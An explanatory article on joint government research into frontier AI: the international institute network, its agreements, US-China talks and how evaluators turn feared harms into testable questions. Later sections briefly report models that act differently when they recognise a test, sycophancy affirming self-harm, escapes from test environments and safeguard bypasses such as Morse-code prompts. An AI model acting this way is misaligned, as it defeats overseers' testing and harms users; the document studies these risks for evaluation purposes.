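# Joint research by governments on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI models

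## Frontier models, government institutes and the international network

In joint government research on frontier AI, public bodies from several countries test the most capable AI models together, compare their findings and try to agree on what they mean. Governments first promised to do this at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The main forum is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Each member takes part through an institute, meaning a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, or through a similar public office.

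### Models, evaluations and risks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most capable models of its time. The definition goes back to the UK government's publication *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which also covers narrower systems that could cause harm. Because the best models keep improving, a model can be at the frontier when institutes plan a test and well behind it when their report comes out. The governments at Bletchley also wrote that nobody fully understands what such models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict. Outsiders cannot determine from a model's design or training data whether it can, say, break into a computer network, so somebody has to test it.

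An evaluation tests what a model can do by giving it a set of tasks and scoring its answers by fixed rules to produce a result. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model can find security flaws in software. It collects 100 programs with one known flaw each, gives the model each program along with a tool for running code, and counts a pass whenever the model triggers the flaw. If the model passes 62 times, its pass rate is 62%. If the 100 programs are a random sample of programs of that kind, the model's true pass rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 52% to 71%. A computer can score this test, but a person or another language model has to grade answers such as advice or long conversations, and graders disagree.

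The result also depends on how hard the testers tried. A capability is something a model can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it does so by default, and better instructions or tools can raise a score considerably. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or only that the testers did not find the right instructions or tools. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026), the AI Security Institute's summary of the Network's discussions, reports that members agreed evaluators may measure either a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, depending on the purpose. The two can give quite different scores for the same model.

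Risk is the likelihood and severity of a harm, and even an accurate measurement of a capability, such as a 62% pass rate on flawed programs, gives neither. How much harm follows depends on who can use the model, whether the developer's safeguards stop them, how many exposed systems contain flaws of that kind, and whether defenders use the model first to find and repair them. Even a modest capability can pose a large risk if millions of people can use it without restriction. Some evaluators use a "risk model", an account of how the measured capability could lead to real-world harm. The Network's summary left open whether evaluations should always have one, and participants noted that some evaluations, such as runs of public benchmarks, do not measure risk at all.

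### Why governments want evidence of their own

Developers test their own models and usually know them best, but they have a stake in the results and choose what to test and publish. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) calls an evaluation independent when evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and findings, and can publish, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers and model access. It adds two practical conditions, that evaluators can run and repeat the tests and that they can continue the work over time.

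Government institutes do not automatically meet this demanding standard. An institute that needs a company's permission to see a model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. But governments, unlike developers, answer for public safety, and they employ people with knowledge that companies may not have. When the United States set up a task force in 2024 to test models for national security risks, it drew on its departments of defense, energy and homeland security and on the National Security Agency, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

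One reason for governments to test together is geography. Companies build frontier models in a handful of countries and sell them nearly everywhere, so most governments are responsible for people who use models made outside their jurisdiction. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from a Bletchley session on the subject, records that a group of governments each recognised a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the models developed in their own countries. They planned to share the results, where they safely could, with the countries where those models would be used. Language is another reason, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Kiswahili or Korean, and no single institute has speakers and testers for every language. Cost is a third reason. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) makes the most recent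 statement of the general case, that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at the summit of November 1 and 2, 2023. Their agenda was to identify shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them, and for each country to make its own policies in response. The signatories accepted that these policies might differ. They also resolved to support an inclusive international network of research on frontier AI safety.

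The group that took up testing was smaller from the start. The chair's statement on safety testing lists ten countries, not including China, and the European Union, along with the leaders of companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The governments planned to work towards shared testing methods and explore lending one another staff. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute on the same occasion. According to TIME, the United States also announced its own institute then, to give the government the technical means to evaluate the newest models. By May 2024 Japan and Singapore had institutes too, and the European Union had an AI Office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council.

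The same ten countries and the European Union met again in Seoul on May 21, 2024, and adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. Much of the Network's work originated in this statement. The signatories acknowledged the need for a "reliable, interdisciplinary, and reproducible body of evidence" to inform policy. The possible steps they named were sharing information about models, monitoring incidents, and exchanging or jointly creating evaluations and data sets. They also stated an ambition to form a network. The commitments were qualified with "may" and "where appropriate", and did not oblige any signatory to share results.

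Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul, but neither joined the network in its own right, and the United States confirmed in September that Kenya would take the last place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on November 21, 2024, with the United States as its first chair. They brought the findings of a small joint test of one of Meta's models, more than $11 million from governments and foundations for research on AI-generated content, and a shared statement on how to assess risks.

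The members differ greatly in what they can do. The British body, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI here), is part of the government's science and technology department. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, and describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The American body, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It writes guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards, and the government's AI Action Plan also directs it to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, as the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* notes. The Canadian institute is also abbreviated CAISI. France takes part through INESIA, its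 national institute for AI evaluation and security.

Singapore's institute is small compared with the British and American ones, but it has been among the leaders of the joint tests. Adan and colleagues coded each member's role in the three joint tests published so far and found that the institutes leading a test also ran the models. Kenya's institute first annotated data and later designed tasks, including some on fraud and phishing, but no document shows it running a model. The EU AI Office ran tests that others had designed. A report that names ten members may therefore rest on tests run by only two or three of them.

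### A new name and a narrower purpose

The UK and US institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names before the Network did. The UK replaced it with "security" in February 2025, and the US institute took its present name a few months later. A proposal to rename the Network too failed at a meeting in Canada that summer because some members opposed it, according to the head of the South Korean institute in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025). The Network took its current name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK became its coordinator.

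The stated purpose changed along with the name. In 2024 the members set out to reach "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations", according to the mission statement that the Department of Commerce quoted at the launch. The UK government's press release on the renaming, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), describes the aim as shared scientific understanding and recognised approaches for "measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI". The newer version keeps testing but drops risks and mitigations. This narrows the purpose, at least on paper, because a body can measure capabilities without estimating how likely a harm is or what would prevent it. The Network's later announcements also leave out AI-generated content, a major theme of the launch.

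The members gave different reasons. The UK government cited evolving priorities and the need for the science to keep pace with the technology, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described trust as the foundation of progress. NIST was blunter, writing in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that US CAISI takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

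Outside observers mostly gave political explanations for these changes. Kraus (2025) wrote *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* four months before the Network changed its name, about a wider turn that already included the British and American institutes. He attributed that turn chiefly to the Trump administration, and also to competition between states, pressure from industry and the growing evidence that AI is useful. Carvao (2025) read the American renaming as a move from long-term risk reduction towards speed and competitiveness. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues more cautiously that each name change had its own cause, but that together they suggest a shift away from checking for catastrophic risks before release as the main public concern. The best evidence of a political cause for the Network's own renaming is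 that, by the Korean official's account, it was proposed after the British and American changes.

The United States was still listed as a member of the Network in July 2026, and US CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and published the resulting points of agreement, although *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the Network's coordinating role as "increasingly nominal" on the grounds that the United States has withdrawn from joint testing. In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed its first guidance document, on automated evaluation. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, as the next subject for such guidance. Dangerous capabilities are also still under discussion,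 and one of the papers that accompanied the Seoul meeting, by the Canadian institute, deals with when to withhold test data on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards.

### Regulation, joint development and hotlines

The same governments pursue several kinds of AI diplomacy at once, and joint research is distinct from joint regulation. Institutes that test a model together produce evidence and recommendations, and each government decides under its own law what to do with them. A regulator, by contrast, can require a test or block a release.

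In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release and for governments to consider a new international body that would set standards and verify compliance. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Australia, Canada and Singapore among the signatories, and the United States, the UK, France and Japan among the countries that did not sign. All seven belong to the Network. Evidently governments can work together on measurement while disagreeing about whether to make rules together, and this may help hold the Network together.

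The institutes examine frontier models that companies have trained, but do not build such models together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop them jointly, separate from the institutions that would regulate and inspect. The paper likens the institutes' evaluations to the safeguards work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Joint development would require the partners to share computing power, trade secrets and the finished model, whereas a joint test can be run without sharing any of these, especially if anyone can download the model.

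An emergency hotline lets one government warn another quickly once something has gone wrong. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up for AI incidents, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported. A hotline can work between governments that share no test results, though they need to roughly agree on what counts as an incident. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), the two countries also plan to exchange practices for testing advanced models, which would be a modest form of research cooperation outside the Network.

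## Deciding with whom to do research and what to promise

Joint research usually starts with an agreement between ministers, and the institutes then have to work with what the ministers promised. Most of these agreements draw on the same five promises, which differ in the resources they require and in how easily an outsider can tell whether the parties kept them.

Exchanging information takes the fewest resources of any form of joint work. Institutes tell one another how they test and what they have found, mostly in private. When institutes exchange staff, each goes without a skilled person for some months. In a coordinated test, several institutes test the same model and compare results, so they need access to the model and someone to write a report. To use common methods, institutes first have to agree on how to set tasks and score answers. Standards are formal documents that companies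 and other governments can also adopt, and they tend to take years to write.

| Agreement | Promised research | Binding? | Who pays? | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US memorandum, April 2024 | Common approach to evaluations, information exchange, at least one joint test; explore staff exchange | No | Each side; no joint fund | Whether a joint test took place |
| US technology deals with the UK, Japan and South Korea, 2025 | Best practice in measurement and standards, better understanding of advanced models | No | No joint fund for testing | Very little |
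| UK–Canada partnership, renewed October 2026 | Regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and methods; work on standards; explore staff exchange and coordinated tests | No mention | No mention | Whether any standards appear |
| UK–Norway statement, November 2026 | Explore sharing of test practice and of knowledge about capabilities and risks | Expressly not | Each side, if it has the resources | Nothing specific |
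| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Common evaluation framework, standard format for publishing findings, incident reporting | No mention | No mention | Whether findings appear in that format |

### Agreements between two governments

The UK–US agreement is a memorandum of understanding, a form that the British government uses for promises it does not intend to be legally binding. Its only measurable promise was a joint test of at least one publicly accessible model. The two institutes exceeded this before the end of 2024, publishing joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both of which they had examined before release. They could do this because each employed testers and had companies willing to give it access to their models, neither of which the memorandum provided.

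In the autumn of 2025 the United States signed broad technology deals with the UK, Japan and South Korea, covering AI and other subjects such as quantum computing. In the AI sections, the governments ask US CAISI and its partner institutes to work on measurement, standards and understanding the most advanced models. The British deal adds an exchange of talent. The governments set no number of tests and no dates. Research included in a larger deal can also be disrupted by disputes over other parts of the deal. In December 2025 the United States suspended the British deal in a wider trade dispute. The 2024 memorandum was not linked to trade talks in this way.

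The UK and Canada first announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024. The Cabinet Office announced its renewal in *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), which is a news story and not a signed text. The firmest promise in the announcement is to establish regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. The governments also intend to develop interoperable standards, meaning standards similar enough for each country to recognise practices that meet the other's. More than two years into the partnership, they promise only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Some of this may already be happening quietly, since the two institutes know each other well from the Network, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement.

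Norway does not belong to the Network, so its statement with the UK brings a new partner into contact with an experienced institute. Its wording is the weakest of the five. According to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the ministers committed to explore collaboration in "potential areas", which include cooperation between UK AISI and AI Norway as well as computing infrastructure, defence and research funding. Cooperation depends on each side's available resources, so the institutes will have to divide their staff between testing and their other work. The ministers did name the bodies responsible, which is useful in a first agreement because a Norwegian tester knows whom to contact. These bodies are the two institutes, the two national cybersecurity agencies for the cyber part, and one ministry on each side to coordinate.

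### The Paris Declaration

On November 9, 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration. The Dutch government lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Early press counts differ. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, reported six countries and ten companies the day after the signing.

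Having companies among the signatories is an advantage that none of the bilateral agreements has, because two governments can promise to test a model that neither owns and the owner can then refuse. But the companies in Paris promised to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators only where this is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and in a way that is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already admits some evaluators could probably keep this promise without changing anything. The promise to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks has fewer conditions, though the companies did not specify to whom they would disclose them, or when.

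The central commitment on joint research is a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared standards and tools. The signatories gave priority to misuse, including for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to the risk that people lose control of a model. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The promise to publish is the easiest to check, because outsiders can see whether findings have appeared. However, the signatories set no deadline or budget and did not specify who decides what counts as sensitive, so a government could publish very little and still comply.

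Only four of the Network's ten members signed: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. Australia, the European Union, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States did not. This is awkward because the signatories want the Network to help make evaluation methods and results comparable across regions. Scott notes that China, Google and Meta had not signed either, that the declaration remains open to new signatures, and that it is unclear how anyone would enforce it.

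None of the absent governments appears to have given a reason in public. The American absence fits a position that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had set out in September. He supported international dialogue on AI but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Paris signatories put research and regulation into one document. It contains the evaluation framework, along with commitments to comply strictly with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities and to clarify legal responsibility for large-scale damage. A government that was happy to compare test methods might have refused to sign because of those commitments.

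That explanation is a guess for the United States and a worse guess for Australia and Singapore, because both had signed the September call for mandatory testing, which goes further than anything signed in Paris. France, Japan and the UK signed only in Paris, and Canada is the only member of the Network that signed both. So a missing signature is weak evidence that a government does not want to do research with the others. The government may have objected to a single paragraph or to the host, or it may not have attended.

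### The United States and China

The two countries whose companies build most of the strongest models have no research agreement with each other. They have only a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and it took them two attempts to establish both.

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes this to the Americans sending technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips. A two-year freeze followed, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to try again. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott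 Bessent, then described the aim as a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors.

Chinese and US officials held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. At the Washington summit later that month, the two governments made the dialogue a standing arrangement. Its purpose, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), is to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI. The governments also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, but neither promise involves testing a model. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what one side would tell the other.

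In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, as given in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), include nothing about testing practices. Xi asked for closer communication on the security risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

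It is not clear whether officials also held the separate expert round planned for November. As of early December 2026, neither government has announced a joint test, a shared method or an exchange of evaluators, so joint technical work is not part of the arrangement. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Who attends will matter if the talks do turn technical. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to evaluate models often lack political authority and those with authority lack the skill. The paper lists about nine American bodies that could contribute, from US CAISI to the Treasury and the State Department, none of which is clearly responsible for evaluating models. The Treasury Secretary has been the public face of the talks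 so far. Because the dialogue grew out of trade consultations, it also encourages the two sides to bargain for concessions. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, as it did in 2024.

Many proposals call for a modest start. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026) reports that Kyle Chan, speaking at a Brookings event, suggested "selective sharing", in which the two sides begin with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and work out detailed disclosure rules later. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong model because the two sides see the risks differently and the data for such negotiations do not exist.

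玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account on what the November talks should cover, is more ambitious. It calls for a common grading of risks, and for rules on which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens when a side fails to report. It argues that nobody can learn how such risks develop without recorded cases, which depend on reports. If the two sides built the channel this way, it would produce research data as well as warnings.

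### What rivals can study without helping each other do harm

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger of joint technical work depends more on its subject than on the fact of cooperating with a rival. A joint project can do damage by advancing dangerous capabilities, exposing sensitive information, or giving the other side an opportunity to cause harm. Given these dangers, the paper finds that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable subjects.

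A verification mechanism is a technical way to check another party's claims about its AI, such as a claim that a data centre is not training a larger model than its owner declared. Both sides have to trust the tool for it to be useful, and neither will trust one that the other built alone, so cooperation adds something here that separate work cannot. A protocol is an agreed procedure, such as the steps a developer takes when an AI agent breaks out of its test environment. Two governments can write one without showing each other any models.

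A joint test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon poses all three dangers. The questions and the marking scheme may themselves contain harmful information. The prompts and tools that draw out a model's best performance would work on the rival's models too, and the scores would reveal how far each country has got. If the partners share software or computers, either could hide something in them.

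The safe subjects also have weaknesses. Research on verification can uncover ways into the other side's chips and data centres, so it carries less risk but still some. Protocols are safe largely because they contain so little, and a procedure written without evidence about how models fail may not be very useful. At the Brookings event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed more substantial topics: how to evaluate the risk of losing control, how to test systems that may behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build closed environments that a model cannot escape.

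It seems better to sort projects by what the partners would have to share than by research field. Most of the danger in a joint evaluation comes from sharing dangerous tasks, elicitation techniques and results for secret models. Two institutes could avoid sharing any of these if, for instance, they compared ways of detecting that a model has recognized a test, using an open-weight model that both can already download. Research on confining models in closed environments is a harder case, because a rival who knows exactly how a laboratory confines its models also knows where to look for gaps.

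### A few allies or a wide membership

Governments disagree about who should belong to such arrangements. Those who favour a small group of allies can point to the UK and the US, which published a joint test less than eight months after their memorandum. Allies can tell each other things that they would never share with a wider group, and the UK and Canada intend to use their existing intelligence partnership for sensitive reports. Keeping the group small also loses less than it might seem to, because only a few institutes have the staff to run difficult tests. Even in the Network, two or three members have done most of this testing.

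The strongest argument against a small group is that it depends heavily on its largest member and that other countries have little reason to accept its findings. The suspended British technology deal illustrates the dependence. As for acceptance, the Chinese foreign ministry objected on November 16 to drawing ideological lines in AI and forming closed, exclusive circles, according to *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026). The ministry was answering a question about a supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, but it could easily extend the objection to joint testing. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

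Supporters of wide membership begin with where the models are made and used. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence said in October that the top Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with 15% earlier in the year. A group without China has no regular way to learn how Chinese developers test their models or what has gone wrong in their laboratories. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials make a more self-interested version of this argument. They think safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

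But each side would gain insight into the other, and Chinese officials can presumably make the same calculation. Any institute can also test China's open-weight models without permission, which removes part of the reason for inviting China to join. Large groups have trouble agreeing on anything demanding, which is probably why so few of the Bletchley signatories took up testing.

Governments can accommodate both sides of this dispute by choosing different members for different tasks. Each additional country helps with translating tests, defining an incident or agreeing on how to report a score, and this work reveals little sensitive information. Work with unreleased models or dangerous test material should be limited to a few institutes that trust each other. Other countries would then receive conclusions they cannot check. The institutes could reduce this problem by also running the same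 method on an open-weight model and letting anyone repeat that part.

### A checklist for reading an agreement

Legal force is no help in telling a productive agreement from an empty one, since none of the agreements described here clearly has any. Loose wording does not settle the matter either. The governments in Seoul in May 2024 hedged nearly everything they promised, and a joint test still followed within six months, probably because several institutes had testers ready and chose a model that anyone could download. With that in mind, these are the questions to put to a new agreement:

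- Do the parties promise a product that someone can count? "At least one joint test" is such a promise, and "exploring coordinated evaluations" is not.
- Is there a date, or at least a next meeting with a technical agenda?
- Which institute will do the work, and does it employ people who can run tests? This probably matters more than anything in the wording.
- Where will the model come from? Either a company has agreed to give access, or the partners have picked an open-weight model.
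- Whose staff and money will the work use? If it depends on "available resources", ask what the institute would have to drop.
- Will the parties publish the results, and who decides what to hold back?
- Could a dispute over trade or defence stop the research?
- If the agreement is a renewal, what did the partners produce under the previous one?

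## Turning a feared harm into a question that can be tested

Partners who have agreed to do research together still have to choose a question. The harms named in their agreements, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over AI, are far too broad to test. An institute can test something narrower, such as whether a model finds a certain kind of flaw in a certain kind of program. Narrowing a feared harm to a testable question takes reasoning more than experiment, and a mistake at this stage spoils the result however carefully the institutes run the test.

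### From a worry to a measurement

To test the worry that criminals will use AI models to cheat people out of their savings, for example, the institute first describes who would do what to whom, and in which order. In one version, the fraud has four stages: the criminal finds a likely victim and collects personal details, makes contact under a false identity, keeps up the conversation until the victim pays, and moves the money out of reach.

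The next step is to list the abilities that each stage needs. Finding victims requires searching and combining public records. Keeping up the conversation requires persuasion, a consistent story and fluency in the victim's language. Moving the money depends mostly on bank accounts and accomplices, so a better model may make little difference there. A police officer who works on fraud would probably correct this list in several places, so it makes sense to ask one before writing any tasks.

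The institute then picks an ability and defines it precisely enough to measure, which gives it a measurement construct. For example, "keeping up a false identity through 100 text messages with a wary adult, in English or Kiswahili, without the adult noticing" is specific enough, while "persuasion" is too vague. *Best Practice*, the guidance on automated evaluation from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators write such a definition first, state what it leaves out, and measure its components separately. Without separate measurements, a model that tells a flawless story in clumsy Kiswahili could get the same score as a fluent model that keeps contradicting itself, even though only the first would be dangerous in English.

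Once the institute has tasks that measure the construct, it states which results would change its decisions. It might write down that it will ask the developer for stronger safeguards if the model escapes notice in more than 30% of conversations, start a larger study if the figure is between 5% and 30%, and set the question aside for six months if it is lower. If no result would make the institute act differently, it should test something else.

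Governments should write down the highest acceptable score before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, a government whose own company built the model will be tempted, after seeing a score of 32%, to decide that 35% is a sensible limit. The Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start work with the model.

Nobody has a good general method for setting the limits. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) offers two partial solutions. Evaluators can name failures they will not accept, however rare, or they can compare the system's results with those of an earlier version, a similar system or a human doing the same job. For the fraud, comparing the model with an ordinary swindler seems more workable, because no government can say what rate of successful deception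 is tolerable.

### Tasks that stand for the ability

An evaluation has construct validity to the degree that it measures what it is meant to measure. A set of 200 multiple-choice questions about how scams work would be a bad test for the fraud. The questions are cheap and a computer can mark them, but a bank's fraud department would also score well, so a high score would not show an ability to commit fraud. A better test is a role-play in which consenting volunteers exchange messages with several strangers, knowing that some are impostors, and report anyone they suspect. Similarly, Singapore AISI says evaluators should use summaries of conversations between clinicians and patients, rather than exam questions, to test a system that writes up medical consultations.

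Even the role-play may lack external validity, meaning that its results may not carry over to the real world. If the volunteer is a colleague who has to answer every message, the model will look more persuasive than it is, because real people stop replying. But real criminals choose people who are likely to fall for them, so a panel of alert volunteers could make the model look too weak. Researchers would do better to recruit from the groups that swindlers target, let participants walk away, and give the model the tools a criminal would have.

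*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) found that benchmarks and audits often lack construct and external validity. Many also lack internal validity, so a score reflects the model's skill at taking tests rather than the ability being tested. The problem is worst for abstract constructs such as deception or power-seeking, where people disagree about what counts as an example.

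### Why an average score can mislead

Suppose a model has a 0.8 probability of completing each of the four stages of the fraud. Its probability of completing the whole fraud is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If the probability for one stage drops to 0.1, the probability for the whole fraud drops to about 5%.

| Model | Success at the four stages | Average score | Whole fraud succeeds |
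|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 80% | 41% |
| B | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | 62.5% | 5% |
| C | 0.625 at every stage | 62.5% | 15% |

Models B and C have the same average, yet C succeeds three times as often. If the next version of B improves at its one weak stage, its average rises from 62.5% to 80%, which looks like ordinary progress, but the fraud becomes eight times as likely to succeed.

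The multiplication assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the odds at the next. This is often false. A trusting victim who believes the false identity is also more likely to pay. With 80% success at each stage, model A's overall success rate could be anywhere from 20%, if no attempt failed at more than one stage, to 80%, if the same attempts succeeded at every stage. The overall rate can never exceed the rate at the weakest stage, which for model B is 10%. To learn more, testers have to run the whole chain, or start each stage from what the model produced in the one before.

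A weak stage also protects people only while nobody else can do that stage for the criminal. A criminal with an accomplice who moves money well can use model B for the other stages and return to a 41% chance of success. At 5% per attempt, again assuming independence, twenty attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success, and a thousand attempts produce around fifty victims. Sending a thousand messages costs a swindler almost nothing. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might lose months with each failure and attract attention, so they would find it harder to make up for a 5% success rate by trying again.

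### What each kind of evidence can show

Knowledge questions test whether a model has the information that a stage requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models have surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. This is good evidence that a shortage of expert advice holds attackers back less than it once did. It doesn't show that a beginner with that advice could do the laboratory work, so high scores on such questions mostly shift concern to the next stage.

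When a model completes a task, such as finding a flaw in a program and demonstrating that it can be exploited, testers have less left to infer. But the result can still overstate or understate the model's ability, because models sometimes pass by using a loophole and sometimes fail because the testers stopped too soon. UK AISI has found that evaluations with a fixed computing budget can systematically underestimate agents, especially newer ones. Counting completed tasks can also miss unsafe behaviour. In a joint test on 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks, Singapore AISI and its Korean counterpart saw agents finish the job but mishandle sensitive data.

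Uplift studies measure how much a model adds to what people can already do. Researchers give some participants the model and others only internet search, for example. If 30% of those with the model complete the task and 10% of those without it do, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Unlike automated tests, these studies can capture the effect of people misreading good advice, asking the wrong question or giving up. But they are expensive, and slow enough that the model may be out of date by the time the results come out. The volunteers are also not criminals, and the task often has to be a harmless stand-in for the real one.

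One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but even a hundred failed attempts don't prove that it is secure, because other testers, or the same ones with more time, might get through. Participants in one large competition found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products, according to Bengio and colleagues. Song and colleagues mention that researchers discovered only after one system's release that it gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. Safeguard tests matter less for open-weight models, because users can remove many of the safeguards.

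Finally, propensity tests examine what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. They add little for fraud, where the criminal supplies the intention. For loss of control, they matter as much as capability tests, because a model able to evade supervision is dangerous mainly if it is inclined to do so. They are also the tests most vulnerable to evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of Claude 4.6's alignment because the model so often said it was probably being tested. The Network warns that a model may notice it is being tested without saying so.

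In safeguard and propensity tests, the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. In April 2025 OpenAI's own evaluations missed that GPT-4o had begun agreeing with users so readily that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Tests can also miss misbehaviour by chance. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 cases a day in a product with a million daily conversations.

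### The questions that governments share

Governments agree fairly well on which risks to study. Almost every joint document covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Loss of control means that AI systems act autonomously and end up outside human control, with no clear way of regaining it.

The Singapore Consensus is the broadest research agenda on these subjects. It grew out of a conference on April 26, 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and it divides the research into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, and control after deployment. The contributors wrote as individuals, so the document binds no government. But they were a rare mix, including staff of the British, French, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean institutes and of the EU AI Office, alongside researchers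 from Chinese universities and American companies. No one from US CAISI is listed as a contributor to either the 2025 or the 2026 edition.

The 2026 edition came out of a second conference, in May, with participants from 13 countries. Bengio and colleagues added a fourth area, society's resilience to failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also set priorities for each risk, and these indicate which step from harm to measurement is missing in each case.

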